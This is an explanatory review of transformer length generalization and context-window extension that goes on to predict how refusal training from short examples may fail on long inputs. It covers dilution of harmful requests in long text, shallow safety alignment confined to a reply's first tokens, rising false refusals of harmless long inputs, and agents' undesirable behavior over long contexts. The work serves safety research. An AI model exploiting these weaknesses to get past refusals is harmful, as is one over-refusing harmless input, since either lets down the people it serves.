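The best of ten models got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right. With RoPE, no position encoding, or another penalty-based encoding, even the best of ten was visibly less accurate beyond 60 digits.

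The ten FIRE models trained on the same examples in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. All ten had a training loss close to zero and perfect accuracy up to 40 digits, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. The researchers then trained 15 more models, one for each combination of three sets of starting weights and five data orders. Results also varied with the data order, although some starting weights did well with every order.

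None of the usual remedies made success reliable. Larger models gave mixed results, and a 5-million-parameter model reached 80% on 100-digit sums, ahead of one with 268 million. Weight decay, which pulls the weights slightly toward zero at each training step, made success slightly more likely. Dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's internal values during training, made no significant difference at a rate of 0.1 and did severe damage at 0.2.

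Training on longer examples helped more than proportionally. Models trained on addition with up to 10 digits didn't generalize to longer sums at all. Training on up to 20 digits gave good results up to 25, training on 30 up to 45, and training on 40 up to 100. The longest length with good results therefore rose from 1 to 2.5 times the training length, but these figures come from the best runs with a recipe designed for addition.

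The random seed alone can change results on long inputs, so a developer who retrains a model with the same data and recipe would need to repeat any long-context safety tests.

### What happened after these experiments

The 2023 and 2024 results did not displace RoPE, but developers partly adopted the idea of leaving out positional encoding. SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters that Hugging Face released in 2025, uses RoPE in some layers and no positional encoding in others. Theorists turned to proofs about particular rules. In 2026, Yang and colleagues wrote that length generalization varies from problem to problem for reasons that are still unclear. They also noted that in experiments on addition, where models trained on 30 digits succeeded on 60, adding more data past a certain point made little difference.

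Transformers still fail beyond their training length, but now at longer inputs. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) tested the released SmolLM3 on a task where the model must learn from many examples in its prompt. Its score rose from 54.5 at 8,000 tokens to 78.2 at 64,000, the longest length it had trained on, and fell to 4.6 at 128,000. Developers usually respond by training the model further on longer text, often while stretching RoPE to cover the new range.

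### Overfitting to the training length

Vasylenko and colleagues mainly investigated whether training itself can damage length generalization. They trained transformers with 400 million parameters on 40 billion tokens in sequences of 2,048. To limit the effect of positions, they replaced RoPE with NAPE, which uses ALiBi in some attention heads and no position encoding in the others. Throughout training, they tested the models on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens with RULER, a set of synthetic tasks that require finding and using information in long text.

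With weight decay, which is standard practice, the models did best on the longer texts after 12,000 to 28,000 training steps, then got worse on them for the rest of the roughly 80,000-step run. Without weight decay, the peak score was 55% higher and came at 44,000 steps, but by the end of training the score had fallen to nearly half of that peak. The researchers call this length-based overfitting. The model fits the training length and gets worse at other lengths, much as a model that overfits in the ordinary sense fits its training examples and gets worse on new ones.

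Weight decay is a remedy for ordinary overfitting, so it is surprising that it speeds up this kind. Dropout slowed the decline, but only with a change in where it acts. Each layer of a transformer starts by normalizing its input, which means dividing the vector by its typical size. Standard dropout comes before this step. It sets a share *p* of the values to zero and divides the rest by 1 − *p*, which keeps the average the same but makes the typical size larger. The normalization then divides by too much, and the next step receives smaller values in training than it will in use. The shrinkage factor is approximately

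(1 + *κp*/(1 − *p*))^(−1/2),

where *κ* compares the size of the part that dropout acts on with the size of the whole input (as a ratio of mean squares). With *p* = 0.3 and *κ* = 0.5, the values in training are about 9% too small on average.

Applying dropout after the normalization removes this mismatch, but the values still vary more in training than in use. The researchers' variant, variance-preserving affine dropout, also corrects this difference by rescaling and shifting the values. For values with mean 0 and variance 1 and *p* = 0.3, ordinary dropout multiplies the survivors by 1.43, which raises the variance to 1.43, while the variant multiplies them by 1.20, which keeps the variance at 1.

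By 12,000 steps, the 400-million-parameter model with this variant had overtaken the best results of the models without dropout. After 44,000 steps, it scored 60% higher than the model without weight decay. At the end of training, the model with weight decay scored 40 on RULER at 2,000 tokens and 3 at 4,000, while the model with the new dropout scored 44 and 35. The dropout model's score fell to 12 at 8,000 tokens, so dropout shifts the failure to longer inputs but doesn't remove it.

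The result may also explain why dropout hurt performance in Zhou and colleagues' addition experiments. Vasylenko and colleagues attribute the harm to dropout's usual placement, but they did not rerun the addition task to check.

### How SmolLM3 reached 64 times its training length

For a test at larger scale, Vasylenko and colleagues took an early version of SmolLM3 that had trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens. They switched the layers with RoPE to sliding-window attention, in which each token can attend only to the previous 4,096 tokens. They let the layers without positional encoding continue to attend to the whole text. They then trained the model on another billion tokens, still in sequences of 4,096.

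The table shows scores out of 100 for RULER as a whole and for a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the model must retrieve one planted item from a long filler text. All the dropout models in the table used a rate of 0.3.

| Model | Needle, 4K | Needle, 8K | Needle, 16K | Needle, 256K | RULER, 4K | RULER, 8K | RULER, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
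| Sliding window only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 83.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sliding window, more training without dropout | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Sliding window, standard dropout | 100 | 82.2 | 6.2 | 0 | 76.1 | 22.5 | 0.9 |
| Sliding window, dropout after normalization | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 74.1 | 50.6 | 25.5 |
| Sliding window, variance-preserving dropout | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.2 | 77.8 | 54.3 | 27.4 |

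The model's perfect score at 256,000 tokens, 64 times the training length, was only on the simplest retrieval test. On the wider set of tasks, the same model lost about a third of its score at twice the training length and about two thirds at eight times. The gain also came with a loss at short lengths, where the model's RULER score fell from 83.5 to 74.1 and its average on eight standard short benchmarks fell from 68.8 to 65.7. At a dropout rate of 0.1, scores on the short benchmarks didn't fall, but the needle score dropped to 75 at 16,000 tokens and almost to zero at 128,000.

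With a sliding window, no RoPE layer computes a score for a distance longer than 4,096 tokens, so the change avoids unseen distances instead of teaching the model to handle them. All the models that received more training had the sliding window, so the experiment does not show what dropout would do for a model with ordinary RoPE.

The model also seems to have been close to succeeding at longer lengths. Averaging the weights of ten checkpoints from earlier in SmolLM3's training, with the sliding window but no additional training, raised the needle score at 8,000 tokens from 0 to 41. Averaging 20 raised it to 66, but scores at the training length began to fall.

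### Why these are separate causes

Kazemnejad and colleagues isolated the effect of position encoding by training models with the same data and settings but different encodings. The SmolLM3 results show that other factors also matter. The sliding window kept every RoPE distance within the trained range, but the model still scored zero at 8,000 tokens until its training included dropout.

Vasylenko and colleagues also tested Mamba2, which processes text in order and therefore needs no positional encoding. A version with 1.3 billion parameters and a training length of 2,048 tokens had a perfect needle score up to 8,000 tokens but scored zero at 16,000. Brief further training with dropout after normalization raised the score at 16,000 to 100. Since Mamba2 has no positional encoding, unseen positions can't explain why it failed or why the further training helped.

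These two causes may not be the only ones. Attention spreads over more text as the input grows, and adjusting it for length to counter this raised the scores of SmolLM3 with variance-preserving dropout by about another 8 points on the prompt-examples task at 128,000 to 512,000 tokens. The experiments also don't show what changes inside a network as it overfits to a length.

Unseen positions probably don't explain why a model that learned to refuse from short requests fails at 50,000 tokens if it was pretrained on long documents, since pretraining already covered those distances. Overfitting to length is harder to rule out, because fine-tuning on short requests also trains the model on a narrow range of lengths. However, Vasylenko and colleagues studied pretraining, and they measured text prediction, retrieval and question answering, not refusals.

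## How are context windows extended, and does instruction following extend with them?

Developers usually extend a context window by changing RoPE's rotations so that distant tokens produce angles close to familiar ones, and then training the model briefly on longer text. Instruction following extends too, but less reliably. Models that learned to follow instructions from short examples often still do so on much longer inputs if their pretraining covered those lengths, but training on examples with long documents has given better results on some of the harder tasks.

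### Position Interpolation

The obvious way to extend a context window is to keep training on longer text. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, tried this with Meta's LLaMA models, which have a window of 2,048 tokens. (This is a different Chen from the one cited for *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*.) After 10,000 training steps on longer text, the model could find a hidden number only up to 2,560 tokens back.

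Their alternative, Position Interpolation, shrinks the position numbers. If *L* is the original window and *L*′ the new one, RoPE treats the token at position *m* as if it stood at position

*m* × *L* / *L*′.

Position interpolation extends a context window from 2,048 to 32,768 positions by multiplying each position by 1/16, so position 16,000 becomes 1,000. A token 16,000 positions back gets the rotation previously used for a distance of 1,000, and neighboring tokens are a sixteenth of a position apart. The model was not trained on fractional positions, but their rotations lie between rotations it was trained on.

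Chen and colleagues also explain why interpolating between trained positions is safer than extrapolating beyond them. Under RoPE, an attention score is a sum of smooth waves in the distance between tokens. This sum can stay small at every trained distance and become very large just past the last one. Between two neighboring trained distances, the score can differ from a straight line by at most about *dh*/295, where *d* is the number of entries in the query and *h* is the most that any one pair of entries can contribute. Outside the trained range, the bound is at least 2*dh*, about 600 times looser. These are worst-case limits, so the actual errors may differ by much less.

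With interpolation, 1,000 training steps were enough to extend a 7-billion-parameter model's context window to 32,768 tokens. On books, the extended model had a perplexity of 7.23 at 2,048 tokens and 6.77 at 32,768, while the original model had a perplexity of 7.20 at 2,048 tokens and over 1,000 beyond that. The extended model could also find a hidden number anywhere in its new window, although the test counted a distance as reached if the model succeeded at least 20% of the time.

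The extension lowered the model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about a short passage from 76.1% to 64.7%, and its scores on four other short benchmarks by 2 to 6 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that answering the yes-or-no questions depends on exact word order, which is harder to determine when neighboring positions are squeezed together.

### YaRN

*YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) adjusts RoPE's pairs of numbers according to how fast they rotate. It leaves the fast pairs alone because they distinguish neighboring tokens, so the order of nearby words stays intact. It slows the pairs that don't complete one turn within the original window by the full extension factor, as Position Interpolation does.

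Let *r* be the number of turns a pair makes within the original window, *θ* its rotation speed and *s* the extension factor. The new speed is

(1 − *γ*) *θ*/*s* + *γθ*,

where *γ* is 0 if *r* is below 1, 1 if *r* is above 32, and (*r* − 1)/31 in between. The limits 1 and 32 are the values that Peng and colleagues recommend for Llama models. The table applies the formula to an extension from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens, where *s* = 16.

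| Original speed *θ* | Turns in 2,048 tokens | New speed, Position Interpolation | New speed, YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 326 | 0.0625 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 16.3 | 0.0031 | 0.026 |
| 0.001 | 0.33 | 0.00006 | 0.00006 |

YaRN also sharpens attention, which partly offsets dilution. It multiplies every attention score by (0.1 ln *s* + 1)², which is 1.63 for *s* = 16. For a token that scores 5 points above 32,767 others, this raises the lead to 8.2 points and its attention weight from 0.45% to 9.6%. A token with a lead of 2 points still loses most of its weight to dilution, so the correction helps strong matches far more than weak ones.

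Peng and colleagues extended Llama 2 models from 4,096 to 64,000 tokens in 400 training steps. They then doubled the extension factor and trained for 200 more steps, still on text of 64,000 tokens, and report that the resulting models worked at 128,000 tokens. They write that earlier models extended with Position Interpolation began to degrade beyond a factor of about 8, whereas Chen and colleagues reported a sixteenfold extension.

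### What current models use

Recent models extend their context windows with YaRN, Position Interpolation or a higher RoPE base. The base is the constant, originally 10,000, from which RoPE computes its rotation speeds. Raising it slows the slowest pairs most and leaves the fastest pair unchanged. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that DeepSeek-V3 uses YaRN and that Hunyuan-A13B, which has a 256,000-token window, uses a version of the higher base. *Instella* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers raised the base from 10,000 to about 3.7 million while extending its window to 128,000 tokens. They tried other ways of scaling RoPE and found only minor differences.

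Some developers now adjust the rotary position encoding only in the layers that attend to the whole text. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), Gemma 3 does this with Position Interpolation, and OLMo 3 and Mellum 2 do it with YaRN. The other layers use a sliding window and don't need the change. In the Mellum 2 experiments, a model trained on longer text with the encoding unchanged collapsed beyond 32,000 tokens.

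Architecture matters as well as the extension method. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) compared models with small differences in architecture after extending them to 64,000 tokens, once with YaRN and once with another method. The same architectures performed better both times.

In *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) studied how context extension affects a model's internal state. They averaged that state at each position over 32,000 texts, which cancels out the meaning of the words and leaves a vector that depends on position. They also ran six small models with a training length of 2,048 tokens on texts of 8,192 tokens. Only two kept a stable perplexity, and in those two the position vectors past the training length still resembled the earlier ones. The researchers conclude that extension methods work by producing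 position vectors that lie between familiar ones.

### Long positions on short text

The compute needed to train on long text grows with the square of its length. *PoSE* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) avoids most of this compute by giving short texts high position numbers. Its method, positional skip-wise training, splits a 2,048-token example into two chunks and adds a random skip to the positions in the second. The first chunk might keep positions 0 to 799 while the second moves from 800–2,047 to 9,800–11,047. The model then has to relate tokens whose position numbers are about 10,000 apart, while processing only 2,048 tokens. The split and the skip change with each example, so over many examples the model covers every distance up to the target length.

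PoSE combined with Position Interpolation almost matched training at full length. On government reports, a LLaMA model trained on 16,384-token texts had a perplexity of 4.59 at that length, and the PoSE model, trained on 2,048-token examples, had 4.60. On mathematical documents, the perplexities were 2.53 and 2.60. Zhu and colleagues also used 2,048-token examples to extend the model to as many as 128,000 tokens.

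The method works better when the chunks are unbroken. When Zhu and colleagues gave every token a random gap, as in the randomized encodings that worked well for small models on exact tasks, perplexity on the government reports rose to 15.16 at 16,384 tokens. It also rose from 4.74 to 11.63 at 2,048 tokens, so the gaps damaged what the model had already learned.

PoSE shows that positions and text length are partly separable, but following an instruction about a long document is a stricter test than perplexity.

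### Short instructions with long positions

*Long Context Alignment with Short Instructions and Synthesized Positions* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to instruction data. Its method, SkipAlign, takes ordinary conversations of up to 4,096 tokens and skips position numbers between turns, so that positions run up to 100,000. If the first question and answer occupy positions 0 to 1,499, the second question might start at position 60,000.

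The SkipAlign paper compares SkipAlign with ordinary fine-tuning on the same conversations and with packing, which joins unrelated conversations into one long sequence. The table gives average scores on LongBench, a set of question-answering, summarization and other tasks, with inputs cut off at 16,000 tokens. The researchers extended Llama-2-7B's original 4,096-token window by changing RoPE, without pretraining it on long text. Yi-6B-200K had already been trained on long text.

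| Fine-tuning | Llama-2-7B | Yi-6B-200K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 39.1 |
| Ordinary | 41.5 | 43.7 |
| Packed to 16,000 tokens | 42.6 | 44.1 |
| Packed to 50,000 tokens | 43.6 | – |
| SkipAlign | 44.1 | 45.3 |

Ordinary short fine-tuning accounted for most of the gain in both models. SkipAlign added 2.6 points for Llama and 1.6 for Yi. Its advantage was clearer when Llama had to find a planted sentence in a long text. With packing to 50,000 tokens, Llama could do this in texts of up to about 20,000 tokens and scored 50 on average, while with SkipAlign it could do so in texts of up to 28,000 tokens and averaged 61.6. Wu and colleagues explain that packing makes the sequence longer, but each answer still depends only on text less than 4,096 tokens away.

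The position of the skip also matters. Putting it between a question and its answer lowered Yi's score to 42.4, below its score with ordinary fine-tuning. Even the better version of SkipAlign lowered Yi's scores on short reasoning, multilingual and coding tests by about 2 points each compared with ordinary fine-tuning. It also did not improve summarization, where the relevant information is spread over the whole document, a pattern that a few artificial gaps imitate poorly.

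Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *LOGO*, extended the approach to preference training, in which a model learns to make a better answer more probable than a worse one. Developers often use this kind of training to teach refusals as well. LOGO produces the better answer by showing a model only the relevant parts of a document, and two worse answers by showing it irrelevant or incomplete parts. The main part of the training loss is

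−log σ( *β* [ℓ(better) − ℓ(worse)] − *γ* ),

where ℓ is the log-probability per token, averaged over the two worse answers, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the better answer pulls ahead. In this formula, *β* sets how strongly the difference counts and *γ* is the lead that training aims for.

Each LOGO training example has about 8,000 tokens of real text, with positions spread over as many as 80,000. LOGO raised the LongBench score of a Llama 3 model with an 80,000-token window from 42.3 to 47.0. Ordinary fine-tuning on 12,000 real examples of 32,000 tokens each raised the same model's score to 42.8. The two methods also differ in their answers and their loss, so this comparison doesn't show that long positions are better than long text. When Tang and colleagues cut the real text from 8,000 to 4,000 tokens, LOGO did clearly worse, though still better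 than fine-tuning on the long examples. They suspect that with so much stretching, some positions rarely came up in training.

### When short instructions are enough

*How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) provides the best evidence that short instruction examples can be enough. Its ProLong model, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, trained on 40 billion tokens of text in sequences of up to 512,000 tokens. It then learned to follow instructions from conversations that averaged 1,200 tokens and never exceeded 4,100. It scored 55.7 on a mix of long tasks. Replacing 1% of the instruction data with synthetic long examples lowered the score to 54.1, and replacing half lowered it to 43.3.

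*From 128K to 4M* (2025) also reports strong results from instruction examples shorter than 8,000 tokens, for models with windows of up to 4 million tokens. In *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (2023), a long-context version of Llama 2 trained on short instruction data scored 71.4 on questions about long stories and articles, while the standard chat model scored 56.7. Mixing in ordinary pretraining text raised the long-context model's score to 76.2, so short instructions alone had not brought out its full ability.

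Bai, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *LongAlign*, found a much larger gap. They extended a 6-billion-parameter model's context window to 64,000 tokens with 10 billion tokens of pretraining on long text, then fine-tuned the model on short conversations, either alone or with added questions about real documents of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. GPT-4 graded the answers to 50 realistic requests about long texts on a scale from 1 to 10. The model averaged 3.73 with short conversations alone, 5.97 with 5,000 long examples added, and 6.21 with 10,000, while its scores on short tasks stayed about the same.

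The ProLong paper suggests that models like the one in LongAlign had too little pretraining on long text, and that long instructions partly made up for it. That is plausible, since ProLong had 40 billion tokens of such pretraining, four times as many. But Instella also had 40 billion, in sequences of up to 256,000 tokens, and its developers found that synthetic long instructions notably improved results on long tasks. Instella is smaller than ProLong and got its long examples from a different model, either of which might explain the different results, but no experiment separates these explanations.

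The content of the short examples may matter more than their length. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing From Short to Long*, fine-tuned copies of a model with a 64,000-token window and tested how well each found random codes hidden in long essays. Fine-tuning on general chat data alone lowered accuracy on three of the four tests at long lengths. Adding 800 examples that contained only the sentence with the code helped, but accuracy fell when other text surrounded the sentence. When the 800 examples also included about 1,000 tokens of irrelevant essay, accuracy stayed above 90% on all four tests at up to 32,000 tokens. When they included 64,000 tokens of essay, accuracy was almost perfect, and the difference between the two was largest on the hardest test, where the model had to find several codes.

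A model can learn from short examples to ignore irrelevant text, but only if the examples contain some. Even then, a skill can weaken at lengths well within the context window. In *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning*, Mehta, Yin and Durrett (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, which has a native window of 32,000 tokens, to retrieve a particular earlier passage from a conversation. They trained it on 60 conversations of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. Their method combines YaRN with random position numbers whose range grows during training. The table gives accuracy by conversation length, in thousands of tokens.

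| Fine-tuning | 4–8 (trained) | 8–16 | 16–32 | 32–64 | 64–128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 36.5 | 46.5 | 16.5 | 5.6 |
| Ordinary | 99.8 | 96.6 | 74.6 | 54.5 | 31.7 |
| With YaRN | 89.1 | 69.2 | 61.9 | 61.9 | 44.1 |
| With PoSE | 77.8 | 54.5 | 43.1 | 53.6 | 37.5 |
| Randomized YaRN | 96.0 | 69.2 | 79.8 | 72.8 | 68.8 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model's accuracy fell by a quarter between conversations of 4,000–8,000 tokens and those of 16,000–32,000. Unfamiliar positions can't explain this loss, because the model's pretraining had covered those lengths. The longer conversations weren't obviously harder either, since the model without fine-tuning did better on them than on the shortest ones. The result resembles overfitting to the training length, though Mehta and colleagues did not test that explanation, and their test had only 147 examples. On a reasoning task with 4,000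 training examples of up to 8,000 tokens, the same kind of fine-tuning held up much better. Accuracy averaged 95.1% at the trained lengths and fell to 88.9% at 32,000 tokens and 63.0% at 128,000.

In the table, random positions more than doubled accuracy at the longest lengths, 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, but did far worse than ordinary fine-tuning at 8,000 to 16,000.

### Preference training on short examples

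Preference training has used mostly short examples, even for models with long context windows. *LongPO* (2025) notes that only about 0.1% of the alignment data for Llama 3.1 was long, to protect its performance on short inputs. Instella's developers used preference examples of at most 2,000 tokens and found that this training still improved results on long tasks.

LongPO is based on the idea that a model's preferences can weaken as its input grows. It compares the model's responses in short and long contexts and trains the model to keep its short-context preferences on long inputs. This beat ordinary fine-tuning and standard preference training by more than 10 points on both long and short tasks. The gain suggests that preference training on short inputs does not fully carry over to long ones.

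All these studies test helpfulness and accuracy, using long inputs in which a model must find a code, answer a question or summarize a document. None of the results shows how often a model refuses a harmful request in a long input. Better instruction following can't substitute for that measurement, because a model that follows instructions more reliably at 100,000 tokens may also follow harmful ones more reliably. Instella's preference training was meant to make answers safe as well as helpful, but the improvement reported at long lengths is on long-context tasks.

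## What do these results predict for safety behavior learned from short examples?

Research on length generalization supports five predictions about models that learned safe behavior from short examples. The predictions are inferences, because most of the experiments tested arithmetic or retrieval. They start from the rule the model has to apply in a long context, because one safety rule can be much harder for a transformer than another that sounds equally simple.

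### Three safety rules as programs

The table shows three safety rules written in the style of C-RASP, a language based on counting and comparing that is used to predict which rules transformers extend to longer inputs. The rules assume that a model can already recognize a harmful request, a harmful step or a relevant instruction when it reads one. That is a large assumption, but it isolates the difficulty that length adds.

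| Rule | Program |
|---|---|
| Refuse if a harmful request occurs anywhere | Count the harmful requests so far. Refuse if the count is at least 1. |
| Stop when many small steps add up to harm | Count the harmful steps so far. Stop if the count is at least 20, or whatever the limit is. |
| Obey the latest instruction that applies | No program works at every length. |

The running total stays simple in some harder versions. The program can add the count of more damaging steps several times, and it can subtract when a step is undone.

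In the latest-instruction rule, *a* is an instruction that permits an agent to delete files, *b* is one that forbids it, and *e* is all other text. The rule depends on whether *a* or *b* appears last, and Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program can determine this. If the instruction can change only once, from permitted to forbidden, a program only has to look for a *b*, as in the detection rule. Each further change allowed adds a few lines to the program.

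*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* uses a stricter model, with fixed precision and no positional encoding, in which a transformer behaves like a machine that can never return to a state it has left. Such a machine can detect harmful content by moving once from "nothing harmful yet" to "harmful." It can also track a running total that only rises, by moving up through 20 states and stopping. It can't obey the latest instruction, because that requires moving back and forth between "permitted" and "forbidden."

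### Prediction 1: Simple detection carries over better than combining or tracking

Zhou and colleagues' conjecture about short programs implies this ranking, and experiments on the latest-instruction rule support its lower end. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) tested a minimal version of the rule. Their strings contain instructions to write a bit, ignore a bit or read, and at each read the model must return the last bit written.

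The researchers trained transformers on strings of 512 symbols in which about one instruction in ten was a write. The models could score perfectly on new strings of the same kind, but they made sporadic errors on strings of the same length in which only one instruction in a hundred was a write. They also made errors on dense strings, where the last write was close by, so distance from the last write is only part of the problem. Sharpening the attention cut the errors about tenfold, but no remedy removed them all. An older kind of network, which reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory, made no errors in any of 100 runs when trained on a twentieth of the data.

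Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, found a similar weakness in 39 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models read lists that repeatedly assigned new values to each of 46 categories, such as visual art, and then had to give either the first value or the latest. With three values per category, accuracy averaged about 94% on both questions. With 300, it fell to 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest.

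Larger models were better at recalling the first value, but size made no significant difference in recalling the latest one. More than half of the errors on the latest value were earlier values from the same category. These results fit the theory, in which there is a program for finding the first occurrence but not the last. But Claude Opus 4.5 did almost equally well on both questions, so not every model has this weakness. The test also can't separate the effect of length from that of the number of competing values, because both grow together.

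The running total should fall between the other two rules, and short examples may not teach it at all. If no training example contains more than five harmful steps, a model that never stops gets every example right, and "never stop" is a shorter program than counting to 20. Even a model that learned to count would have more trouble detecting the limit in a long text, because attention takes averages. Going from 19 to 20 marked tokens raises their share by 0.1 percentage points in a 1,000-token text, but by only 0.001 points in a 100,000-token text.

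Real tasks are also harder than the program's counting task, because whether a step belongs in the count can depend on the other steps. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that agents build complex actions from basic ones that may each be harmless or look harmless.

### Prediction 2: Detection weakens as the harmful share of the text falls

Suppose a fraction *r* of the tokens belongs to a harmful request, and each of these tokens has an attention score *d* points above the rest. The request then receives this share of the attention:

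*r*e^*d* / (*r*e^*d* + 1 − *r*).

The table applies the formula to a 20-token request, about the length of an average HarmBench request.

| Text length (tokens) | Harmful share *r* | Attention if *d* = 5 | Attention if *d* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 75% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 23% | 86% |
| 100,000 | 0.02% | 3% | 37% |

If refusal depends on this attention, a model should start to miss subtle requests at shorter lengths than blatant ones. Length enters the formula only through *r*, so a text ten times as long with ten times as much harmful material gives the same result. If detection still changed with length at a constant harmful share (an absolute-length effect), the cause would have to be something else, such as overfitting to the training length.

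The formula describes a single attention head. A real model has many heads, and later layers can use the output of earlier ones, so the percentages are not estimates of refusal rates. Liu and colleagues proved a more general version of this dilution result for weights of a fixed size.

### Prediction 3: Long training on related tasks carries some safety with it

To follow the detection rule, a model searches the text and refuses if it finds something harmful. Only the search depends on length. Short safety examples can teach the refusal, and other long tasks, such as answering questions about a whole book, can train the search. If refusal uses the same search, it should work at lengths that no safety example covered. This is length generalization transfer, in which a model handles longer inputs on one task because it trained on a related task at those lengths.

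Transfer between two tasks should depend on how much of the network they share. Veitsman and colleagues examined the internals of models that copied text forward or backward. Forward copying relies on attention heads that look up what followed an earlier token, and backward copying on heads that look up what preceded it. Fine-tuning on one direction strengthened its heads. Disabling the heads for one direction ruined copying in that direction and hardly affected the other.

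Transfer should therefore help detection more than it helps the latest-instruction rule. Finding a fact that appears once in a book gives a model practice in searching, but not in choosing the most recent of several conflicting statements. A model could also find a harmful request but fail to refuse it, because helpfulness training on long inputs rewards the model for acting on what it finds.

### Prediction 4: Longer examples extend reach more than extra short ones

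A model can't learn to stop after 20 harmful steps from examples with five, however many it sees, while a few examples with more than 20 steps could show it the limit. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* turns this into a bound on the error at any length beyond the training length. With *N* random training strings of up to *K* symbols,

error ≤ *ρB* / (*N* × *a*(*K*)).

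*B* grows with the size of the models, and *ρ* is a small constant. The factor *a*(*K*) is the chance that at least *C* of *K* random symbols are informative, if each has a 1 in *s* chance of being informative, where *s* is the number of symbols in the alphabet. *C* is a length at which every difference between the learned rule and the true one can show up. The bound guarantees nothing when *K* is less than *C*.

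For *s* = 2 and *C* = 10, the next table gives the number of examples and tokens needed for a fixed error, relative to the number of examples needed when the strings are very long.

| Longest training strings, *K* | *a*(*K*) | Examples needed | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 1.7 | 34 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 31 |
| 40 | nearly 1 | 1.0 | 40 |

Doubling the length of the examples from 10 to 20 symbols cuts the number needed about 600-fold. Beyond 30 symbols, extra length only adds tokens, and more examples are a better use of the budget. The paper also proves that the error can be about this large for some rules, so the pattern is not only due to a weakness in the proof. Its experiments, which test on strings five times as long as those in training, support the prediction.

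The direction of the effect is more useful for safety training than the numbers. The bound assumes random symbols, and its guarantee applies only beyond a length that grows in proportion to the alphabet. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that threshold far exceeds the length of any practical example.

### Prediction 5: Where training gave no guidance, models drift in different directions

A model could learn many different rules that lead it to refuse the same short requests. It could refuse if a harmful request occurs anywhere, if one occurs in the last 600 tokens, or if harmful material makes up more than 1% of the text. Under all three rules, it would refuse a harmful question on its own. If the question is 20 tokens long and sits in the middle of a 100,000-token document, the model would refuse only under the first rule. Short examples don't determine which rule a model learns, so the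 outcome can depend on chance factors such as the random seed, as it did in the addition experiments. In the flip-flop experiments, errors on unfamiliar strings varied between seeds and between checkpoints of the same training run.

Models can also refuse harmless inputs more often as the inputs get longer. Suppose a model checks text in 100-token passages, refuses if it flags any passage as harmful, and wrongly flags one harmless passage in a thousand. With this same rule, it would refuse 0.6% of harmless 600-token inputs and 63% of harmless 100,000-token inputs.

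Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young make a related argument about agents. They expect more undesirable behavior over long contexts because current safety training focuses on short interactions, which puts little pressure on a model to avoid such behavior in long ones. They infer this from what training leaves out and did not measure it, and their argument doesn't predict how any particular model will behave.

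### Safety training and the first words of a reply

The same gap in guidance exists within replies. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared safety-trained models with their pretrained versions on 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. When each pair of models predicted the tokens of a harmful answer, their predictions differed much more for the first few tokens than for later ones.

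The opening words of a reply strongly affect the rest of it, even in a model without safety training. The pretrained Llama model gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests, and the pretrained Gemma model to 85%. When the researchers started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot," the rates fell to 2% and 1%. The models had already learned in pretraining how a reply with such an opening usually continues, so safety training could get good results by changing little more than the opening.

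Qi and colleagues give two reasons why training stops there. People who write example refusals don't first write half of a harmful answer, so the examples never show a model switching from a harmful answer to a refusal. And when training scores a model's own replies, a model that always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful start, so it receives almost no penalty that could shape later tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the pattern to the training signal, which is concentrated on early tokens and fades at later ones.

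Later work suggests that training methods can change how far into a reply the effect of safety training reaches. When Qi and colleagues added examples that begin with a harmful answer and then turn to a refusal, the effect reached further. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that, averaged over three models, suppressed unsafe text at tokens 20 to 100 of a reply 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model writes an assessment before it decides whether to answer, and the effect of training spreads over the assessment and peaks near the decision.

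*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signal of harm grows stronger as a harmful reply continues, but shows clearly only at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Inserting that marker again in the middle of a reply makes the model refuse more often. The model therefore detects the harm but doesn't act on it.

Like the earlier result about the first 10 tokens of a reply, these studies concern output length, not input length.

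### Where the analogy is weak

Refusal should generalize to longer inputs more easily than arithmetic, because the right response to a request for bomb-making instructions is the same after 100 tokens as after 100,000. Longer addition problems have longer answers, and each digit can depend on all the digits after it. Refusal is also measured as a rate, so a few errors don't count as failure.

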